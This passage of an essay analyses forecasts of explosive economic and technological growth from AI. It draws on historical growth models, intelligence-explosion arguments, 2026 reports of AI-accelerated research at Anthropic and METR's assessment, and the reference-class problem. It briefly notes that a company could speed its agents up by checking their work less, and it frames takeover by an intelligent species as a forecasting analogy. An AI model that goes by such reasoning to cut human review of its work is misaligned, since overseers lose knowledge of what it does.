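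An error in one population estimate could erase the trend of accelerating growth. Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500 imply that growth averaged 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% after it. But nobody can rule out that the population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million. Growth would then have slowed, from an average of 0.042% a year to 0.034%.

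In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the first 1,500 years of the common era are probably too poor to use. But he thought this changed little, because the best data start around 1500 and show growth rising century after century, which a model with constant rates fits badly. A model with three separate modes also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He argued that people take the modes seriously mainly because of a general feeling that farming and industry were revolutions, which is also guesswork.

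Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* is exactly 1, although any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. He agreed that growth may well have sped up in bursts, but said this gives little reason to doubt a future explosion, since Hanson's model consists of bursts and forecasts an even more violent explosion. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in *A note on historical economic growth*, though he thinks the case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker if the past were a series of separate modes.

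Garfinkel is right that we can't use the ancient figures to distinguish between these models. In all of them, output grows far faster now than it did a thousand years ago, which is beyond serious doubt. Whether growth will speed up again depends on what caused the earlier acceleration and whether that cause still operates, and we can't learn this by fitting curves to ancient population figures.

### Why growth stopped speeding up

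Since about 1900, output per person in the richest countries has grown at around 2% a year, with no sign of acceleration. If larger economies always grew faster, the United States would be growing much faster now than it did in 1900.

Most economists who accept Kremer's feedback think falling birth rates ended it. For most of history, more output meant more surviving children. From about 1880, families in the industrial countries used rising incomes to have fewer children and educate them for longer, so more output no longer produced more people. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Kremer had allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, where population growth eventually falls as people become richer.

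Ideas may also have become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones proposed that technology rises each year by *gpA*^φ, where a φ below 1 means that each percentage gain takes more work as technology advances. Growth then settles at

growth rate of technology = *n*/(1 − φ)

where *n* is the growth rate of the population. With φ at zero and a population growing at 2% a year, technology also improves by 2% a year. If the population stops growing, progress gradually fades. Davidson thinks a theory of this kind is about 75% likely to be the right explanation of the past century's steady growth. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, the theory implies that economic growth will slow as well, unless something other than people starts having the ideas.

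Davidson doubts that growth stopped accelerating only because ideas became harder to find, though he thinks it reasonable to be unsure. In several of the models he studied, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still risen with output, even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate economists have measured.

Steady growth is hard to explain. In most theories that try to account for technology, growth stays constant only if some quantity has one exact value, and the smallest change sends growth towards zero or infinity. This is a reason to think the steady growth of the past century may be temporary, but it doesn't tell us whether growth will speed up or slow down.

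### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At 30%, it would double every two years and eight months. His main argument is that AI could restore the feedback between ideas, output and workers. If machines could do any job a person can do, at lower cost, a company or a country could use its output to build more workers. More ideas would again lead to more output, more workers and still more ideas.

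An example from Open Philanthropy shows why growth then speeds up. Suppose one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology produces one unit of output, and that over a generation people invest enough to double all four. Twice as many workers with twice the equipment and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. The next generation invests four times as much, which triples each input from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold to 36. Technology drives the acceleration because every worker can use the same idea at once.

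In the most comprehensive survey of long-run forecasts that Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The average forecast was 2.1%. But the survey showed the experts only twentieth-century data and didn't ask about AI, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Their answers show that specialists didn't expect explosive growth, but are weak evidence of what specialists would expect if AI could replace workers.

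Another objection is that world growth has never come close to 30% a year. Davidson answers that the same argument would have failed before. Growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and each rate was far above any earlier one. This is a fair answer to someone who treats 30% as impossible, but the first two dates rest on the poor data that Garfinkel criticized.

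If new ideas become harder to find, the feedback could also weaken until it no longer produces explosive growth. Roodman estimates from American data for 1930 to 2015 that each doubling of technology makes the next equal percentage gain about 16 times as expensive. In his example of an economy where labour grows with output, growth would still tend to explode unless that figure reached about 1,000. But the example gives natural resources, which are fixed, a weight of only 10% in production. A weight of 25% would lower the threshold to 16 by the same formula, so the difficulty he estimated would be just enough to remove the guarantee of runaway growth. The chance of explosive growth from AI therefore depends heavily on how much AI would need land, energy and minerals that investment can't readily increase.

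The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised a related problem in 2017, that a few essential tasks might resist automation. If every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, and AI does 90% of the work for free while people move to the remaining 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. At 30% growth a year, that would take less than nine years, after which the tasks left to people would limit output. The economy could therefore grow explosively for a while without approaching infinite output. Davidson accepts that this may happen, but points out that firms would have strong reasons to automate the remaining tasks or reorganize their work to avoid them.

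He puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. This combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows if it does. AI has advanced a long way since he wrote in 2021, which mostly affects the first number. The second depends on bottlenecks outside AI, including the slow adoption of new technology, so better AI alone would change it much less.

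### Productivity in 2026

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) challenges an assumption that nearly all these models share. Economists normally assume that productivity, the amount people produce with given labour and equipment, rises by a percentage of its current level. The paper presents strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it rises by a roughly fixed amount instead. Professional forecasts also fit that pattern.

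The difference is large over long periods. If productivity is 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1% a year now but by only 0.5% a year a century later, when it has reached 200. Growth would tend to slow as economies advanced, whereas a hyperbolic model predicts that it would speed up.

This finding doesn't rule out Davidson's scenario, because it comes from economies where people did almost all the research. Kremer considered a case where each person's inventions add a fixed amount to technology, and population growth still sped up, roughly in line with population raised to the power of two-thirds. Growth sped up because the number of inventors rose with output, as the number of AI researchers might. But the number of human researchers has also risen greatly over the past century. If productivity still gained only a fixed amount each year, each researcher must have added less and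 less, and the same could happen with AI researchers.

World output was still growing by roughly 3% a year in 2026, without the acceleration these models describe. Davidson took the lack of early signs in economic data as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about two decades, but not a reason to doubt it much beyond that. Even Roodman's model, taken literally, puts the first year of 30% growth most likely around 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't yet refute it.

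## Which human delays would also apply to AI

The gap before farming lasted as long as 290,000 years. At the recent pace, world output would go through the same number of doublings in about 25 years. A forecaster could also measure the gap in human lives or generations, and the choice of unit depends on what the forecaster thinks held people back.

### The gap in person-years and generations

If early humans were held back by having too few people to think things through, it makes sense to measure the gap in person-years (one person living or working for one year). The gap contains fewer person-years than its length suggests because so few people were alive.

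The most quoted figures come from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which counts about 9 billion births between 190,000 and 8000 BCE. It assumes 80 births a year for every 1,000 people, or one for every 12.5 person-years, so 9 billion births imply about 112 billion person-years. But the Bureau's own population figures imply many more. It estimates that 2 million people were alive in 50,000 BCE and 5 million in 8000 BCE. At the assumed birth rate, even a constant population of 2 million would have had 160,000 babies a year, or 6.7 billion over those 42,000 years, but the Bureau counts only 1.1 billion. If the population instead grew at a steady rate from 2 to 5 million, the total from 190,000 to 8000 BCE rises to about 240 billion person-years.

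Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a blog post whose author could not reproduce the Bureau's method either, notes that estimates for 10,000 BCE run from 1 million to 20 million people. Any total could therefore be several times too high or too low, and the evidence doesn't support a figure more precise than a round 200 billion person-years. The total depends less on the starting date than the calendar gap does. Starting from the Jebel Irhoud fossils adds over 100,000 years to the gap, but only about 11 billion person-years to the total if 100,000 people were alive at any time.

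Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) If each agent thought as much in a year as a person does, they would need 6.7 million years to do as much thinking as the foragers did. A million agents at ten times human speed would need 20,000 years, and a billion at that speed would need 20 years.

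Fixed numbers are misleading here, because the number of agents is growing. A population that starts at *N* and multiplies by *k* every year has lived this many person-years after *t* years:

*N*(*k*^*t* − 1) ÷ ln *k*

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that trends in computing would allow the number of AI workers to grow about 25-fold each year. At that rate, a workforce that started with 30,000 agents would accumulate 200 billion person-years in a little over five years. If it grew fivefold each year, it would take ten years.

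If the obstacle was passing on knowledge, generations are the better unit. There are about 10,700 human generations in 290,000 years, at 27 years each. If each new AI model counts as a generation and one appears every four months, 10,700 generations would take about 3,600 years. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, 10,700 generations would take about 1,200 years. But developers can also copy a learned skill exactly, and if each copy counts as a generation and takes an hour, 10,700 generations would take about 15 months.

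| Unit | Size of the human gap | Assumption about AI | Time AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 200 billion | 30,000 agents at human speed | 6.7 million years |
| Person-years | 200 billion | A million agents at ten times human speed | 20,000 years |
| Person-years | 200 billion | A billion agents at ten times human speed | 20 years |
| Person-years | 200 billion | 30,000 agents, 25 times as many each year | 5 years |
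| Generations | 10,700 | A new model every four months | 3,600 years |
| Generations | 10,700 | A copied skill every hour | 15 months |
| Doublings of output | 1.3 | One doubling every 19 years | 25 years |

The longest of these times is more than five million times the shortest, and none of them is a forecast. Foragers spent most of their lives finding food, looking after children, talking and sleeping. Nobody knows what share of their time went into working out something new, but if it was one hour in a thousand, only 200 million person-years went into invention, and a million fast agents would match that in 20 years instead of 20,000. AI also starts with what the foragers' descendants worked out, so it does not need to repeat the process. And if the ice-age climate made farming impossible, more thinking would not have made it start much sooner.

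Adding researchers also speeds up research less than proportionally, because researchers often duplicate each other's work without knowing it and some steps have to wait for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times as much research effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold. A billion agents working for a year would therefore achieve much less than the same amount of thinking spread over centuries.

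### The case from research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They base this on the supply of researchers, not on such conversions.

The effective number of human researchers grows by at most about 4% a year, while the number of AI workers could grow by about 2,400% a year, or 600 times as fast. Each year, companies increase their computing power for running models about 2.5-fold, and better methods cut the computing power needed to run a model of given ability to about a tenth, so companies can run about 25 times as many AI workers as the year before.

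While AI does very little research, its growth hardly affects the total. Suppose AI does a thousandth as much research as people do, and that amount grows 25-fold each year. After three years, AI would do more than 15 times as much as people. Its growth rate would not have changed, but anyone watching only the total would see a sudden jump.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much extra research effort a century of progress in a decade would need. They use a standard equation in which

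growth rate of technology = α*S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows at 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Making progress ten times as fast immediately requires 21.5 times as much effort, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times its original level.

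In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after it matches the human effort. It still grows ten-millionfold in a decade, which amounts to more than 300 years of progress under the equation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more hardware. The loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first automated researchers double performance but the next raise it by only half, the acceleration soon fades. Based on studies of past software, they estimate a roughly even chance that the loop would last. Their argument that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade doesn't depend on this loop.

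The argument for a fast transformation depends on AI reaching the human level in research, and on thinking being most of what research needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that laboratory work, equipment and experiments that must be run one after another would slow progress. They reply that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine didn't advance at all. They add that millions of years of AI thinking could go into choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results, and that large rewards would lead people to run more experiments in parallel.

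Their point about averages makes the claim easier to defend but less important. A century of progress in mathematics would not by itself produce houses or cures, and most of what people mean by transforming the world involves physical things. Their point about experiments is better. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion working hours to match one year of its output. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and it doesn't replace every experiment. Where the data doesn't exist yet, AI would have to wait for someone to collect it.

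In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more cautious version of the argument. Suppose AI researchers start with the tasks that many can do at once, until almost everything left has to wait for an earlier result. Ten million times as much effort would then make technology advance about 13 times as fast. That is still above the tenfold target, but the calculation does not account for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear once they include this.

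### What faster thinking leaves in place

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, called Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the time a project needs, and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If thinking takes up 60% of a project's time, making it a thousand times faster speeds up the project only 2.5 times, compared with about 20 times if thinking takes up 95%. The speedup therefore depends mostly on how much of the work is something other than thinking, which differs a great deal between writing a program and breeding a crop.

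Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine that December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months. Some of the remaining time was needed for volunteers to develop immunity and then encounter the virus in ordinary life. Regulatory procedure also added time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

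The vaccines also show how far people can shorten these delays, without thinking any faster, when they badly want to. A new vaccine had normally taken many years. This time, governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages that they would usually have run in turn. Plant breeders can likewise get several generations of wheat in a year by growing it under lamps.

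| What slowed people down | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Raising and teaching each new person | No, once developers have trained a model |
| Losing skills that few people knew | Hardly, as long as somebody keeps the files and the hardware |
| An ice-age climate | No |
| Waiting for harvests, animals or patients | Yes, wherever the work involves living things, though simulation and parallel trials can help |
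| Building and making things | Yes, for chips, power stations, data centres and robots |
| Agreeing on rules | Yes, while people make the rules and AI companies obey them |
| Getting others to change how they live and work | Yes, for anything that needs customers, but much less inside an AI company |

The delays in agreeing on rules and adopting new habits resemble those of early farming more than the purely technical delays do. Villagers who wanted to own their fields had to persuade their neighbours, just as people who want to put AI in charge of a hospital ward have to persuade doctors, insurers and courts. These social delays are also the easiest for a determined group to avoid. A company needs hardly anyone's agreement to use AI in its own laboratory, and criminals use it without seeking agreement at all.

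Slow institutions can also make fast progress more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving within a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. People would have had a tenth of the time to consider each development, as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Slow human decisions delay AI only if it has to wait for them.

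### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change and bases it on delays of this sort. It separates inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organizations adopt those products and reorganize around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the economic effects to take decades.

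People who expect AI to spread slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required. The change was slow because owners had to learn a new way of running a factory, and many waited to rebuild until the old building wore out.

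Narayanan and Kapoor also compared people today with early humans, who had much the same brains but far less power because their knowledge and tools were worse. They concluded that power comes mostly from technology and that AI can add to the power of the people who use it. This is close to the cultural explanation of human success. The comparison doesn't show that people will keep control of a tool that can also act by itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat keeping control as work that people still have to do.

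Software spreads faster than electric motors did, since a company can offer a new AI model to millions of people on the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that trying a tool is a much smaller step than rebuilding a job around it, and the history of electricity supports them. Their argument is weaker for AI research, because a laboratory can adopt its own model immediately. AI could therefore improve a great deal while most hospitals and banks were still deciding how to use an earlier version.

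Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders had made a more extreme case for delay in 2023. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), cheap and capable robots (60%) and no derailment by regulation (70%). The list shows how much besides intelligence such an outcome needs. But small errors in the same direction can change the result greatly. Ten steps at about 58% each would give the same 0.4%, and raising each step to 75% would give 5.6%, fourteen times as much.

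### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a meeting the center held in July 2025, where experts disagreed about whether automating AI research would speed it up dramatically. Some saw AI as one more software tool for researchers. One company has since published several measurements.

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Leading means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborates, which means it does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic reports that AI does none of the measured work entirely by itself.

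Anthropic reported these figures about its own work, with Claude as the rater. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then examined how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how far AI had automated it.

AI's share of the work is also not the same as the gain in speed. If Claude led 26% of the work, measured in time, and did it instantly while nothing else changed, research would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and AI do together. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the overall gain in speed as considerable but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of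 the same document gave a central estimate just below two times and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an outside assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, was that progress on Anthropic's own combined index of test scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

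Some of this difference could come from the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's published estimate for an earlier set of models was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

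METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace of progress by about 70%, much more than people would have guessed from the fairly steady scores of released models.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's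 own analysis.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported much larger gains, estimating that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence because respondents gave them little thought. In a review that May of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at judging such effects. But a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. By Amdahl's law, that would happen if AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest.

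People seem to be one of the remaining sources of delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that the company's engineers could no longer review code as fast as Claude produced it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarizes a later staff study, which found that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer. Setting up and supervising agents also rose from 10% of people's sessions with AI in autumn 2025 to 22% the next spring. Code submissions per engineer had risen about fivefold in six months, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, though the researchers pointed out that more code isn't necessarily better code.

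An agent that waits 80% of the time could do up to five times as much if nobody made it wait. Unlike a growing season, this delay exists because people want to make decisions and check the agent's work. A company in a hurry could remove much of the delay by checking less, but it would then know less about what its agents were doing.

If the pace stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic gets ten years of progress in five, but an explosion would require the pace to keep rising. METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and is not confident. According to the post on thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. It is naive mainly because AI has probably taken over the easiest tasks first, so the share of the work that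 Claude leads could climb quickly to 80% and then stay there for years.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. It also found that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### AI outside the laboratories

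Other organizations have changed more slowly. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in September 2026 that AI tools had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Making a product that people use also requires deciding what to build, testing it and finding users, and AI had evidently helped much less with those steps.

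In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Adoption often speeds up partway through, so it may happen sooner. But the survey counts any firm that uses AI at all, and most of those firms have probably not reorganized their work around it.

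Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers on 23 November 2026. According to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, the customers valued AI mostly for getting more work done or improving their service, and less for cutting costs. Employees had lost jobs to automation at only two of the firms, though about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI. One law firm found that its junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts, so it had them correct the drafts with senior colleagues. Anthropic sells AI to these firms, and they are probably keener on it than most. Even so, the interviews describe people working out new arrangements one office at a time, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

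The spread of farming suggests that a technology can spread without waiting for existing groups to adopt it. Few of Europe's hunter-gatherers took up farming, and farming families largely replaced them. New companies built around AI could similarly take business from older ones that never reorganized. Farmers needed more than 3,000 years to cross Europe because they had to raise each new generation of farmers. A new company can copy its AI workers at once, but it still has to raise money, satisfy regulators and win customers.

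## How much a single history should move a forecast

Factory owners took about forty years to get the main benefit of electricity, while Cortés brought down the Aztec empire in just over two years. A forecaster could use either case as a precedent for AI, and the two would lead to very different forecasts. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, and the base rate (the share of cases that turn out a given way) differs among them.

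### One event, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a man of 60 will live to 80. He smokes, and he also runs marathons. Smokers his age are less likely than average to live that long, and marathon runners are more likely. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't settle which group the insurer should use, because neither group falls within the other and the insurer may have hardly any records of people in both.

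Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. He suggests that an event strictly has a probability only relative to some class or condition. If so, the man has no single true chance of reaching 80, but the insurer still has to decide which figure to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check which groupings best predicted deaths. Nobody can do that for the arrival of human-level AI, where a forecaster has at least five reference classes to choose from.

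| Class | Example | Time it suggests | What changed in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | *Homo sapiens* before farming | 40,000 to 290,000 years | People began to produce food |
| People arriving with better tools | Spaniards in Mexico, Polynesians in New Zealand | 2 to 200 years | An empire fell, or large animals died out |
| Changes of growth mode | Farming and industry, as Hanson extrapolates them | a few years | World output grew much faster |
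| Technologies used across the economy | Electric motors | about 40 years | Factories became much more productive |
| Ordinary software | Early tools for personal computing | years to decades | Many people adopted the tools, but the inventors gained no great power |

Averaging the times would not help, because the longest is more than 100,000 times the shortest. A forecaster who gave 290,000 years a weight of 1% would get an average of at least 2,900 years, whatever the times for the other classes. The times also measure different changes, so more than one could be right.

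The software example comes from the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, which people would use to build still better ones. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Hanson argued that if tools that improve one another could suddenly make a small group powerful, Engelbart's team should have had a good chance of becoming powerful. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small improvements from many builders and users, as well as a few key insights.

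Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought human brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed partly because of how quickly the brains' output improved their own abilities. An AI that helps write the next AI resembles Engelbart's tools as long as people direct most of the work, but the resemblance weakens as people do less of it.

### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about such comparisons since at least 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) claimed that no past cases were similar enough to AI to support an outside view. He thought an outside view needed cases that were nearly independent and followed the same odds. An analogy doesn't meet that standard, and people tend to choose one after deciding what they want to conclude.

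Hanson thought this standard was too strict. He proposed collecting past predictions of events that people had called unprecedented, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson already had a good idea of what such a collection would show, and that somebody would have to decide which predictions belonged in it. To illustrate the second problem, he asked why they shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N.

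Experiments support the outside view for routine tasks. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes one in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. Yudkowsky compares outside-view forecasts of such tasks to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones.

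He worries that AI may change the process that produced past trends. Computer chips had improved at a fairly steady rate for decades while human engineers designed them. If minds running a million times as fast took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, whatever the earlier trend.

Yudkowsky also objected to how Hanson had used the outside view in a 2008 post. Hanson had told readers to expect excuses for treating the next change in growth as an exception, and had suggested that people prefer the inside view because it shows off their knowledge. Yudkowsky thought this discouraged further argument by making it look like vanity. Hanson thought this was unfair because he had kept discussing Yudkowsky's arguments long after the post. A reader added that predicting an argument will be weak is different from refusing to hear it.

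Hanson described the difference between outside and inside views as one of degree. Outside views rely on features that many people have found useful, while inside views use longer chains of inference from less familiar ideas. His caution about long chains is sound, but choosing a reference class also requires an inference of this kind, because the forecaster has to judge which similarities will affect the outcome.

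In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommended giving up the term “outside view”. In his experience, people used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by a guessed amount, or doubting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. His list of things people called outside views and his list of things they called inside views both included the same well-known model of AI timelines. He worried that people trusted all these methods because reference classes had done well in forecasting research, and he advised them to name the method they meant.

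One reviewer replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and that the distinction had often improved the reviewer's judgment. Another reader still found it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo agreed that just asking people what they meant would be sensible, but stood by his stronger advice.

He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because it can rest on a few cases and weaker similarities. By that description, most arguments from human history to AI are analogies. They can still be useful, but the research on shopping and homework gives no reason to trust them.

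### Patterns that are easy to find

Some forecasters look for a pattern across all of history instead of choosing one past event. The AI researcher Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, lists major events, each about half as far from 2040 as the one before. Modern humans spread from Africa 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, the bow and arrow came 256 lifetimes before it, farming 128 and the first great civilizations 64. The series continues to personal computers and the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before 2040. If the intervals kept halving, they would shrink to nothing around 2040. A similar series for computing led him to expect the next radical change by 2015.

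Schmidhuber gives good reasons to doubt his own list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see the series end, so he may have noticed only the events that fitted. He imagines a historian in 1525 who starts with European printing in about 1444, adds Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concludes that history will converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people may give each period about as much space in memory as the one before it, which was twice as long. If so, important events will always seem to be speeding up.

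Finding events that fit such a series is also easy. Schmidhuber allows each date an error of about 10%. Because the target dates are a factor of two apart, those margins cover about 29% of the timeline on a logarithmic scale. If a historian can choose among ten important events for each step, spread evenly along that scale, the chance that at least one will fit is 97%.

Hanson's growth modes are less open to this objection, because he fitted curves to estimates of output instead of picking events. But he still had to choose how many curves to use, and that choice greatly affected his forecast.

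*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives an older example of the same habit. The American historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production into a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society disagree with sceptics largely about how to read history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks new ones keep overall progress exponential. Theodore Modis, who has fitted growth curves to many trends, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-shaped curve for endless growth. A population filling its land follows such a curve. When it reaches 5% of its limit, its growth rate has fallen by only a twentieth, so it is hard to tell from early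 data whether growth is exponential or S-shaped.

A more cautious curve doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In the early 2000s, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted, as a rough illustration, that it would level off at about 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the questions behind this dispute may never have full answers. That seems right for curves drawn through all of history, but too pessimistic about nearer forecasts. For instance, Christiano's prediction about how world output will double can be tested against what happens.

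### A sample of one

Suppose a forecaster decides that the rise of *Homo sapiens* is the right precedent and knows nothing else about AI. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

With no trials, the chance that an intelligent species takes over is one half. After one species has taken over in one trial, the chance rises to two thirds. But if Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* also count as intelligent species, there has been one success in three trials, and the chance falls to two fifths. The choice of which species to count therefore affects the forecast more than the human success does.

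Human success should move a forecast less than an ordinary single case would, because the people studying it belong to the species that succeeded. Imagine a thousand planets, each with a species as clever as ours. On 999 of them the species stays rare until a disaster kills it, and on one it takes over. Only the successful species would have economists who study how it took over. Our success shows that such a takeover is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely it was.

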